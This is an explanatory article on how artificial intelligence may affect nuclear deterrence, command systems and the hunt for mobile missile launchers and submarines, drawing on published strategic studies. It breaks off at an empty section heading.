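# Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Deterrence and Nuclear Command

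## Deterrence, retaliation and nuclear command

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The threat works only if the attacker believes the victim could still retaliate afterwards. That belief depends on hidden or protected weapons, sensors that detect an attack, and leaders who can judge a warning and give an order within minutes. Artificial intelligence (AI) may affect all of these. Software that sorts satellite images or sonar recordings could make hidden weapons easier to find, and software that interprets warnings or proposes options could influence what leaders believe in a crisis. The nine states with nuclear weapons keep their command systems largely secret, so there is little public evidence about AI in those systems.

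### Deterrence and the second strike

Wohlstetter (1958) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that a state deters with the weapons it could still use after an attack, which may be few even if it owns many. Many Western writers in the 1950s had assumed that two nuclear-armed states would deter each other automatically, because even a few hydrogen bombs could do intolerable damage. Wohlstetter argued that a state instead needs "a capability to strike second". This is now usually called second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce strike threatens this capability because it is meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons and command system before the enemy can use them.

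Wohlstetter tested the optimistic view on an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that aggression would be foolish even for a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Rovere pictured ten bombs falling on the attacker. Wohlstetter supposed the bombers were at ten separate sites, in shelters that would be destroyed only if they lay within a bomb's crater, and put the chance of one bomber surviving the attack at about one in a million.

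Survival is one of six obstacles on his list. A retaliatory force must also run safely and affordably in peacetime, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. AI bears most directly on whether the force survives and how the decision is made and sent.

Deterrence also depends on beliefs, which may be wrong. Perceived survivability is the extent to which a state or its rival believes the state's nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A rival that wrongly thinks it could destroy those forces may attack, and a state that wrongly thinks its own forces are vulnerable may launch them early.

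### How nuclear weapons survive an attack

A silo is an underground launch tube of concrete and steel. Satellites can photograph silos during construction, so attackers know where they are, and the missiles inside depend for protection on the strength of the structure and the number of silos an attacker would have to hit. Multiple warheads weaken that protection because one missile can carry several re-entry vehicles that separate in flight and head for different targets. One such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. This gives the owner of the silos a reason to adopt launch on warning, which means launching retaliation after detecting an attack but before it lands.

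A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, and it survives by moving and hiding. Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that an attacker needs to know more than where one launcher stood at one moment. The attacker has to follow all the launchers at once across a large country, pass their positions to its own missiles or aircraft, and hit them before they drive away. However, Wohlstetter observed that dispersed and mobile weapons may need decentralised control, which raises the risk of accidents over years of peacetime operation.

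Bombers are easy targets on the ground and survive by taking off in time. Unlike ballistic missiles, they can turn back after take-off. Keeping them aloft is expensive. In the 1950s, each American bomber flew 31 hours a month, or about 4 percent of the time, according to congressional hearings cited by Wohlstetter. Some of those flights carried no bombs, yet many people believed that a third of the force was in the air and ready for combat at all times.

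A missile submarine carries nuclear ballistic missiles and survives by staying undetected. This protects it only at sea, because in port it is a fixed target. Seawater blocks most radio waves, so reaching a submerged crew is slower and harder than reaching a crew at a silo. States that can afford it keep several kinds of nuclear delivery system, so that a rival who learned to defeat one would still face the others.

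### The nine arsenals

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. States had deployed about 4,012 with missiles and aircraft, and kept 2,100 to 2,200 of these on high alert on ballistic missiles. Nearly all those on high alert were Russian or American.

The warhead figures below come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate updated to the beginning of 2026.

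| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total with retired warheads | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 | silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers, shorter-range weapons |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 | silo missiles, submarines, bombers, fighter aircraft |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 | silo and mobile missiles, submarines, bombers |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 | submarines, aircraft |
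| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 | submarines |
| India | a few at most | 190 | 190 | land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 | land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 | land-based missiles, aircraft |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 | land-based missiles |

These numbers are less certain than they look. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States used to declare their deployed strategic forces under the New START treaty, but it expired in February 2026 without a replacement. France announced early that year that it would stop publishing its figures.

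The mix of forces matters as much as the total. The United Kingdom always keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol, carrying about 40 warheads. If only one is at sea, a rival who found it could threaten all of Britain's assured retaliation. The United States would have to lose many submarines, silos and aircraft at once to face the same problem. China has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, but it appears to store most of its warheads separately from its missiles. India and Pakistan do much the same. Separate storage makes a hasty or unauthorised launch less likely, but it also slows retaliation and adds the storage sites to an attacker's possible targets.

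### Strategic and crisis stability

A state can have a secure second strike and still feel pressure to attack if it suspects that its rival is about to do so. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) examined how such suspicions might feed each other. If one side fears an attack and the other knows this, the other fears that its frightened rival will strike first. The first side, knowing that too, then has more to fear than before. Schelling asked whether a small initial danger could trap two fully rational opponents in this cycle.

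Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, concluded that enemies share an interest in reducing the advantage of striking first, because that advantage makes war more likely even when both sides have it. This interest does not depend on trust. By this standard, oddly, a missile that can hit only cities is safer than one accurate enough to hit other missiles, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. Schelling (1980), *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, added that a low ceiling on both sides' missiles may be more dangerous than a high one, judged by the number of missiles a state could expect to have left after a first strike.

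Strategic stability is a condition in which no side feels pressure to start or escalate a war it does not want, though a side could still start one deliberately. Crisis stability is one part of strategic stability. It means that neither side in a crisis would gain enough from striking first to be tempted to.

*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, a 2026 essay on Schelling's work, notes that specialists have never agreed on one definition of strategic stability. The essay also describes a conflict within Schelling's work. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy read a memorandum in which Schelling advised that the United States, if it used nuclear weapons at all, should use them to show the Soviet leaders that it would accept a higher risk of general war. The defence official Paul Nitze saw no natural end to this, because if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use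 six and the Americans twelve, until one side launched a full first strike to gain the advantages of doing so.

A government that promises to defend distant allies may want its nuclear threats to be credible in a crisis, and the ability to destroy an opponent's weapons makes them more credible. It may therefore fund better ways to find hidden forces while knowing that they make a crisis more dangerous.

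### From detection to order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that states use to warn of attacks and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Early-warning staff use satellites and radars to detect and assess missile attacks. Leaders and officers confer in command posts, which are connected to the forces by radio, cable and satellite, and codes allow crews to recognise a genuine order. The system must be able to deliver a valid order even after heavy damage, and must never deliver a false one.

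A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast may take 15 minutes or less. Infrared satellites usually detect the heat of the rocket motors within a minute or two of launch. Duty officers then check that the sensors are working and try to work out how many missiles are in flight and where they are heading. Both countries look for confirmation by a second, independent method, normally ground-based radar. Radar cannot detect a missile until the missile rises above the horizon, which may be about ten minutes into the flight for a long-range missile.

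Meanwhile, the officers bring the leader and senior commanders into a conference, describe the attack and present prepared options. If the leader orders a launch, the command centre sends the order as a short coded message. Crews check the codes and fire. Missiles in silos can launch within a few minutes of the order, while submarines generally take longer.

These steps leave the leader perhaps ten minutes to decide during an attack by land-based missiles, and often less in public estimates. They may leave almost no time if the missiles come from a nearby submarine. This deadline applies to weapons and command posts that the attack would destroy. Leaders who trust their own submarines at sea to survive have more time to think, because they can wait for the first explosions to learn whether the warning was true.

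China appears to be building a system of the same type. According to Kristensen and Korda, the US Department of Defense assessed in 2025 that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars could then confirm the missile's track early enough for China to launch a counterstrike before the warheads land. These are American judgements, and China has published no such figures. In November 2025 the Chinese government repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Launching on a correct warning might be consistent with that pledge, but China would break it if the warning were false.

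In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. The president can consult advisers but does not need the agreement of the secretary of defense or Congress. The officers who pass on the order confirm that it is genuine, but they do not decide whether it is wise. Russian policy also gives the decision to the president. The defense minister and the chief of the General Staff have communication briefcases like the president's, but outsiders do not know for certain whether a launch requires action by either of them. In China, the authority belongs to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, which Xi Jinping chairs. It is not publicly known whether the chairman may decide without the other members.

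### Three kinds of software

Horowitz notes that states have used rule-based programs to automate many parts of their nuclear infrastructure since the 1960s. Engineers write the instructions for these programs in advance, for example to raise an alarm if a sensor reading passes a certain threshold. The American system for launch orders works on the same principle, since a person must activate it and it then delivers the message to commanders in the field. Engineers can trace a result back to the rule that produced it, but rule-based programs handle situations their programmers did not foresee badly. In 1983, a Soviet warning system without any machine learning falsely reported an American attack.

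Machine learning replaces many hand-written rules with patterns that an algorithm finds in data. To build a program that recognises missile launchers, engineers can give an algorithm many images that people have labelled, and the algorithm adjusts its internal values until its answers match the labels. Other methods find patterns in unlabelled data. The resulting model often gives a confidence level with its answer. Its reliability depends on how closely the training examples resemble the cases it is later used on. This is a particular difficulty for early warning because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks. Horowitz points out that developers would therefore have to train a warning model on simulated attacks.

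A large language model is a machine-learning system trained to predict the next piece of a text, which enables it to write, summarise and answer questions. In a command post, it could condense intelligence reports or draft a list of options, which rule-based programs do poorly. It can also produce fluent but false statements, and a hurried reader may be unable to tell from the wording that they are wrong.

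Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many NC3 systems. They write that the prevailing assumption is that AI is used mainly for predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring of forces, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to check. It also covers only command systems, not the software intelligence services use to search for other states' launchers and submarines.

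## Finding mobile missiles on land

An attack on a mobile launcher has six steps. The attacker has to detect a vehicle, identify it as a launcher, work out its position, keep track of it, pass the position to a weapon, and hit the launcher before it drives away. AI can help with the first five, mainly by sorting images and combining reports from different sensors. It does little to change how often satellites pass overhead or how long missiles take to arrive. Every step has to work, so if each succeeds 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the attack on one launcher succeeds only about 74 percent of the time.

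### The case for a new era of counterforce

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017) argued that technology is making nuclear arsenals harder to hide and protect. They advised the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and to avoid reducing its own forces.

Lieber and Press used unclassified models to estimate how far improved accuracy has weakened the protection that silos give. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, reports that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. The chance rose because missile guidance improved and the submarine's position at launch was measured more precisely. Lieber and Press concluded that a plausible strike could destroy an arsenal of 200 silos.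 If two warheads are sent to each silo and their errors are independent, the number of silos that survive on average falls from about 166 at the 1985 rate to two at the 2017 rate.

Accurate weapons are useless against a launcher whose location is unknown, so the argument about hidden forces depends on sensors. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press pointed out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, collects a wider range of signals, and sends the results to commanders faster. They granted that finding mobile forces was still a major challenge, and that the most powerful states should be able to keep forces that would survive an attack. Their warning applies most to weaker states with small arsenals.

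### Detecting and locating a launcher

Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that these conditions hold over land about 30 percent of the time. They also checked hourly weather records for two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once for only 64 hours in 2021. An attacker who wanted to photograph every launcher in a large country at the same moment would need daylight and fairly clear skies in many more places.

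The time between satellite images also matters. The American company Planet has 21 SkySat satellites, which together photograph a given place about six times a day and show details half a metre across. If the images were evenly spaced, a launcher moving at 40 km/h could drive 160 km between them. Planet intends to take as many as 30 images of a place each day, which would cut the distance to 32 km. Planet also has more than 150 smaller satellites that photograph the whole Earth daily, but at a resolution of four metres, so a 20-metre vehicle would be five pixels long.

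Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the satellite's path to simulate a much larger antenna, which gives a sharp picture of the ground. A second method detects moving vehicles by the slight change in frequency that their motion causes in the echoes. This is difficult from orbit because the satellite's own motion causes a far larger change.

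In 2007 the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. Fetter and Sankaran report that it could have produced one-metre-resolution images of a given area 20 to 40 percent of the time. On the most optimistic assumptions, it could have followed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 percent of the time. The satellites would have cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Producing images 75 percent of the time would have required 88 satellites.

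Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. Fetter and Sankaran describe 18 launched by the Finnish company ICEYE, which cost $5 million to $10 million each and have a resolution as fine as 25 centimetres, but each can search only about a hundredth of the area that one satellite in the 2007 study could. Judged by search area alone, about 2,100 of them would match the study's 21 large satellites, and they would cost roughly $10 billion to $21 billion to build. Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of small radar satellites could watch the Earth's surface persistently. A rich state may therefore become able to afford the coverage that was too expensive in 2007. It would get that coverage by buying satellites, and AI would only help to use it.

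That help could still be large, since human analysts could not examine everything such a fleet recorded. The US military has begun researching algorithms that search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a nuclear missile.

The vehicles and crews that accompany a launcher can also reveal its location. *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) explains that a mobile missile needs a guard force with its own vehicles, and that most countries keep the warhead crew separate from the launch crew for safety. All these groups have to communicate, and several satellites can locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals they receive from it. Software can also look for vehicles that regularly travel together. According to Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), some analysts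 also expect AI to learn the routines that govern where launchers disperse. An attacker could use those routines to predict where to point its sensors first, but the predictions would be misleading if a crew broke its routine in a crisis.

### Identifying it among other vehicles

Trucks and buses vastly outnumber launchers, so a small error rate can produce many false targets. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that an algorithm that mistook only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could generate about 100 false targets for every real one, which implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. With 100 launchers among a million vehicles, the same algorithm would produce about one false target per launcher. An attacker who already knows roughly where the launchers operate therefore has a much easier task than one who must search a whole country.

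Laboratory accuracy may not carry over to a real search. The US Air Force trained an experimental target-recognition program on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When testers gave it data from a sensor looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90 percent. Fetter and Sankaran consider this overestimate worse than the low accuracy. A commander could ignore a program known to be unreliable, but might approve an attack on the strength of the 90 percent figure.

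### Keeping track and passing on the position

After identifying a launcher, the attacker must recognise it in every later image. If the launcher and a similar truck enter a tunnel together and the software mixes them up when they come out, the attacker will follow the truck. Combining cameras, radar and radio intercepts reduces such mistakes because a decoy that fools one sensor may not fool another.

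Horowitz accepts that algorithms might combine these sources fast enough to follow launchers almost in real time, especially with drones overhead. But he doubts that this would make an attack attractive, because the launchers would keep moving while the attacker passed on their positions and fired. He writes that assuming tracking and striking happen simultaneously places "a lot of faith in uncertain technologies". If the opponent were actively hiding, so much could go wrong that an attacker would probably hesitate. He makes an exception for a surprise attack in peacetime, when the opponent might not be hiding. He adds that military use of AI in this field is too recent to have produced empirical evidence that could settle the dispute.

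Drones are a weak point in the case that mobile missiles can be found, because they normally cannot fly over a rival's territory in peacetime and air defences can shoot them down in war. Satellites avoid both problems but send down enormous amounts of data. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist on nuclear proliferation, asked in Inside Science whether anyone could combine all that data very reliably and deliver the result in time to act on it.

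### Illustration: a launcher with a 30-minute start

Suppose an attacker knows exactly where a launcher is, and a missile needs 30 minutes to get there. A launcher driving at 40 km/h could by then be anywhere within a circle of radius 20 km, which has an area of about 1,257 square kilometres. If each weapon destroys any launcher within 5 km of the explosion, it covers about 79 square kilometres, so the attacker needs at least 16 weapons to cover the whole circle. The real number is higher, because the areas they cover must overlap to leave no gaps. If the missile arrives after five minutes, the launcher has moved at most 3.3 km and one weapon is enough.

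The number of weapons required grows with the square of the delay, so minutes lost in analysis or communication can raise it substantially. At 16 weapons per launcher, attacking 100 launchers would take 1,600, about nine-tenths of the warheads the United States has deployed.

An attacker has less area to cover if the launcher stays on roads. On a single straight road with no turnings, the launcher must be somewhere on a 40 km stretch, which four weapons could cover under the same assumptions. Fetter and Sankaran are less favourable to the attacker, estimating that a barrage would need several to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if the launcher could use several roads or leave them.

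Intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles launched from aircraft or submarines would need hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. The attacker could avoid having to fire a barrage by sending the targets' new positions to missiles in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such messages, for fear that an enemy might interfere with them or even divert a warhead. American ballistic missile warheads also cannot steer after they separate from the missile, about ten minutes after launch.

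Hypersonic glide vehicles, which fly through the upper atmosphere and can change course for much of their flight, might hit a target that had moved. They take 19 minutes to travel 6,000 km, compared with 25 for an ordinary ballistic missile. In the illustration, saving those six minutes would reduce the minimum number of weapons from 12 to seven. Glide vehicles would remove the need for a barrage only if someone was still tracking the launcher and could safely send them its position.

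Launchers are easiest to hit before they leave their bases. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a state able to detect preparations for dispersal might see its last chance to attack. AI could matter more for detecting these preparations than for tracking launchers across the countryside, because watching a few known garrisons takes far fewer sensors.

### Illustration: destroying 100 launchers

A disarming attack has to destroy nearly all the launchers, since even one surviving launcher could destroy a city. Suppose an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and success against one doesn't affect the others. On average, five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the 100th power, or about 0.6 percent. With a 99 percent chance against each launcher, one survives on average, and the chance that none survives rises to 37 percent.

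Real errors would not be independent. The same program might examine images of every launcher, and a disguise that fooled it once would probably fool it many times. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the program works as intended, in which case the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and a 10 percent chance that the defender has a trick that reduces this to 0.59. The average probability is still 0.95, but there is now a 10 percent chance of a case in which, on average, 41 percent of the launchers survive.

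| Assumption | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for each launcher, independent | 5 | 0.6% |
| 0.99 for each launcher, independent | 1 | 37% |
| 90% chance of 0.99, 10% chance of 0.59 | 5 | 33% |
| All 100 attacks succeed or fail together, with probability 0.95 | 5 | 95% |

Correlated errors therefore make complete success much more likely than it would be if the errors were independent, but they also make disaster more likely. In the third case, the attacker has a 10% chance of facing about 41 surviving launchers. An attacker who estimated only the average would miss both possibilities.

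The attacker would also struggle to learn which case applied. Fetter and Sankaran observe that states may never practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime, so no one could test a tracking program against them. They cite the Patriot missile defence system, which failed at first in 1991 because of debris from Iraqi missiles that unexpectedly broke up in flight. Engineers had to make 11 changes to the software before it worked, and a nuclear attack would leave no time for such fixes.

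### Decoys, disguise and attacks on classifiers

Defenders can interfere with every step of the search. Tunnels hide launchers from satellites, although their entrances are fixed and visible. Crews can use landlines instead of radio, or keep their transmissions very short. They can also disperse across more roads, so an attacker needs a larger barrage to destroy each launcher. If a state with 100 launchers built nine convincing decoys for each, an attacker who could not tell them apart would have 1,000 targets. At 16 weapons per target, it would need 16,000 weapons, more than all the nuclear warheads in the world.

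A launcher can also be disguised as something common. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile and launcher inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Fetter and Sankaran say that even the sharpest satellite images could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads. This disguise works against human analysts as well as machines. An attacker would have to rely on other evidence, such as the guards, radio signals or the vehicle's visits to a missile base.

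Other methods exploit weaknesses in image classifiers. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can cause a neural network to give the wrong answer. An image designed to fool one network often fools others with a different design. A defender might therefore train a substitute classifier, find patterns that defeat it, and expect them to work against an enemy program it has never seen. Some researchers have done this with physical objects, such as stop signs altered to confuse driverless cars.

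Hiding a launcher this way would be harder than changing pixels in a file, because the pattern would have to work from many angles and in different light. Paint that works against a camera may also not work against radar. The attacker can train its classifier on such tricks, but those defences have been disappointing so far. In 2020, researchers defeated 13 of them by adapting their attacks to each one. Fetter and Sankaran conclude that neither side has found a method that always works.

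China's People's Liberation Army teaches soldiers to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an enemy's AI misidentifies them, according to *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025). It also teaches them to feed false data into an opponent's systems and to notice when their own machines are wrong. The US Army is working on electronic decoys that "raise the noise floor" around its units (Small Wars Journal, 2025). These programmes concern battlefield forces in general, and there is little public information on whether nuclear launcher crews use the same methods.

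A decoy near a town could draw a nuclear barrage onto the town. A contribution to Opinio Juris' *Symposium on International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2026) asks who would be responsible if a deception led an enemy to attack a place where civilians were present. The law on this is poorly defined.

### Geist's argument that AI favours deception

Edward Geist, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, takes the defender's side of the argument further in *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019), which proposes that AI could help states hide their forces more than it helps others find them. The deceiver has an advantage because it knows where its forces are and can collect unlimited data on them, while the other side has to build its tracking programs from incomplete and possibly false observations.

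Geist and Blumenthal base part of their case on generative adversarial networks, in which one program produces fakes, another tries to spot them, and each improves in response. The method is best known for producing photographs of people who do not exist, but they think states could adapt it to imitate the radar or radio signature of a missile unit. A defender could also combine decoys, false radio traffic and unusual arrangements of real vehicles, which might create a scene that neither people nor programs could interpret. Software for detecting fakes would need genuine examples for comparison, and the defender could spoil these by mixing false signals into its real traffic. Geist and Blumenthal call automated planners of such deceptions "fog of war machines".

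Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) adds two arguments that more data may not help, and Lin explains both in his review of the book. First, some of the data will be wrong, so a program needs a theory of which reports to distrust. If that theory is mistaken, additional reports can make the program's conclusions worse. Second, each new report may rule out some explanations of what is happening, but the program also has to reconcile it with all the earlier ones, and the computation required can grow faster than computers improve.

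The number of ways to match vehicles between images grows rapidly with the number of vehicles. If two images each show ten similar trucks, there are 3,628,800 ways to pair them up, and with 20 trucks there are more than two billion billion. Programs can find the best match between two images without trying every possibility, but no known method is fast in all cases for three or more images.

Lin explains why the computing argument is weaker than it first appears. It applies to the worst cases, and real searches may usually be easier. Programs can also find approximate answers much faster than perfect ones, and an attacker who can tolerate some wasted weapons might accept an approximate list of targets. The attack could fail if the assumptions behind the approximation were false, and a defender skilled at deception would try to make them false.

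Lin finds Geist more persuasive on how defenders would behave. States will change how they operate their launchers as rivals learn to track them. They can test countermeasures against simulations of an attack on their own forces, while the attacker must guess what those countermeasures are. Air forces responded to radar by flying bombers lower, jamming the radar and releasing clouds of reflective strips. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) likewise treats mobile missiles and the systems for finding them as evolving together.

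The war in Ukraine offers some evidence that deception still works under heavy surveillance. In 2025, Ukraine hid small drones in lorries and used them to destroy about a dozen valuable Russian aircraft (Singer 2025, *Wars of Deception are Becoming the Norm. America Isn’t Ready*). But Ukraine had to keep its secret for only one operation, while a missile force has to stay hidden for decades from rivals who can study its habits. A state also cannot easily confirm that its deception is working. Geist and Blumenthal themselves note that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless, and they expect states to feel less secure when neither side can judge what the other is hiding.

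The balance between finding and hiding missiles probably differs between countries. Russia and China have large territories, many roads and the technical skill to develop countermeasures, so destroying all their launchers at once looks very difficult with any publicly described system. North Korea has fewer launchers and much less space. An attacker could also base aircraft and missiles nearby, which would shorten the delay before a strike and reduce the number of weapons a barrage needs. Fetter and Sankaran point out that Russia or China might help North Korea fool American algorithms. Even so, Lieber and Press's warning about small arsenals applies more to North Korea than to the larger powers.

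## Finding submarines at sea

Missile submarines at sea are harder to find than mobile launchers. Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so once a submarine dives deep, sound is the only signal from it that travels far. Crews therefore patrol slowly and builders isolate the machinery from the hull to reduce noise. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a steel vessel about 170 metres long and 13 metres wide still disturbs the water and distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The technical dispute is over how far away anyone could detect these traces.

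### Noticing, following and locating a fleet

A navy might detect a submarine passing through a strait, follow one submarine continuously, or locate a rival's whole fleet at one moment. Only the last would support a disarming strike, but claims about "finding" submarines often don't distinguish between these tasks.

Detecting a submarine in a strait is the easiest of these tasks. The Miyako Strait, a main route from China's coastal seas to the Pacific, is about 250 km wide. Stefanick cites a 2021 Chinese naval study which estimated that a long American listening array on the seabed there would detect a slow submarine at a distance of 5 to 63 km, depending on conditions and on how operators process the sound. An array with a range of 30 km covers 60 km of the strait's width, so five arrays would span it. With a range of 5 km, it would take 25. But the information soon goes out of date, because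 a day later a submarine moving at 10 km/h could be anywhere within 240 km, an area of about 90,000 square kilometres on the ocean side of the strait.

Following the submarine would solve that problem. During the Cold War, American attack submarines, which hunt ships and other submarines, followed Soviet missile submarines on patrol. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The American submarines were much quieter than their targets and could move faster without giving themselves away. They needed that speed because listening reveals the direction of a sound but not its distance, so the follower has to manoeuvre to locate the target.

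Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China. Defenders can also search for followers behind their own submarines as they leave port, or lead a follower past hidden sensors. A beacon secretly attached to the hull would make following the submarine unnecessary, but a signal strong enough for the attacker to receive would probably alert the defender too.

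To show how hard it is to locate a whole fleet, Stefanick imagined ten American attack submarines searching 3 million square kilometres for five missile submarines. He made the task unrealistically easy by assuming that the searchers detect everything within 10 km, never raise a false alarm, meet no resistance, and know which fifth of the area each target is in. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If they moved slowly, they could enter areas already searched, and the searchers would need about 180 days to have a 95 percent chance of finding any given submarine. The chance of finding all five would then be 77 percent, compared with only about 10 percent after 60 days.

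The searchers would also have to follow the submarines they found early until they had found the rest. Stefanick therefore considers it more plausible to follow every missile submarine from the moment it leaves port, starting in peacetime. Doing so would occupy a large part of the American attack submarine force, which shrank from 96 boats in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 to 50 in 2022.

### Sonar and seabed arrays

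Passive sonar only listens, so it does not reveal the listener. Its range depends on how much noise the submarine makes, how well the sea carries it, and how loud the background noise is. In the simplest case, sound spreads evenly in all directions and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so cutting a submarine's sound power to a tenth reduces the range at which it can be heard to about a third.

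Stefanick reports that background noise in the deep central South China Sea can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, noise has recently been rising about tenfold per decade as shipping increases. Such variations can affect detection range more than decades of work on making submarines quieter. Longer arrays and longer listening times help pick out faint sounds, but the sea distorts sound in ways that limit how much either helps.

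Arrays fixed to the seabed can be much longer than those a ship tows. The United States and its allies have used one type, the Fixed Distributed System, since the 1980s. According to *See-through seas*, its underwater microphones float at a depth where the way sound travels shields them from distant noise, so the faint sounds of a submarine overhead stand out. Owen Cote, a submarine specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers such arrays the only truly effective way to detect a very quiet submarine, but their range is short. Their cables are also vulnerable, and in 2021 news reports described unexplained cuts in the cables of a Norwegian surveillance network.

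Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect a silent submarine. But the target can usually hear the pulse from much further away than the searcher can detect the echo, which gives it time to leave. Hull coatings also weaken the echo. In the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar has a range of about 3.5 to 5 km. Operators can place the transmitter and the receivers in different locations, so that only the transmitter reveals its position. This arrangement suits a navy defending its own waters better than one searching a rival's waters in secret. Machine learning could help passive sonar recognise the faint rhythm of machinery, and help active sonar separate a submarine's echo from those of the seabed.

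### Magnetic fields, wakes and lasers

Aircraft can detect the distortion that a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, but only within about 1 km. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance. Some people claim that new quantum sensors could detect a missile submarine at 6 km, where the signal would be 216 times weaker than at 1 km. Software can subtract some of the natural variation in the field, but a more sensitive instrument also picks up more natural disturbances and is easier to fool with decoys. The electric field around a hull is even less useful, since it disappears into the background within tens of metres.

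A moving submarine leaves turbulence and small waves that sometimes reach the surface, where satellite radar may detect them. Chinese researchers who simulated this found that detection becomes much less likely if the submarine is slow or deep, or the wind is strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually slow and deep. A classifier could learn to distinguish their wakes from those of ships, but only if a trace reaches the surface.

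Chinese scientists have proposed satellites that would use lasers to study the upper ocean, which has raised concern that the satellites could also find submarines. Stefanick calculates that a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a ten-metre-wide submarine three times as it passed overhead. At one joule per pulse, the laser would need a power of about two kilowatts, and it would search only a single line beneath the satellite. Clouds would block the laser, and average cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50 to nearly 80 percent.

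### Uncrewed underwater vehicles

The case for uncrewed vehicles is that a navy could afford many more of them than attack submarines. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, thousands of uncrewed vehicles might eventually monitor the oceans closely enough to put American missile submarines at risk.

Energy is one obstacle for uncrewed underwater vehicles. Chinese naval researchers estimated that a large vehicle with an improved power source could travel 560 km at 19 km/h, or 2,780 km at 9.3 km/h. That is about 30 hours at the higher speed and 12 days at the lower one, whereas an attack submarine can stay at sea for months. Diesel engines and small reactors could extend the range, but diesel engines are noisy, and quieting a reactor would make the vehicle nearly as large and expensive as a crewed submarine.

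A navy could instead use a relay in which each vehicle hands the target over to the next. It would not know where the submarine was going, so it would need vehicles waiting throughout the search area. Stefanick estimates that vehicles able to signal each other over 10 km would have to be spaced 10 km apart. Covering 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 of them, plus others in repair or transit. A signal loud enough to travel 10 km could also alert the submarine.

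Better software would help uncrewed vehicles navigate and operate with less supervision, but it would not solve their energy problem. Stefanick expects these vehicles to help defenders first. Vehicles near home can recharge at docking stations and use loud active sonar, and some can act as decoys. Russia's Surrogat, for example, can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 km.

### What machine learning can add

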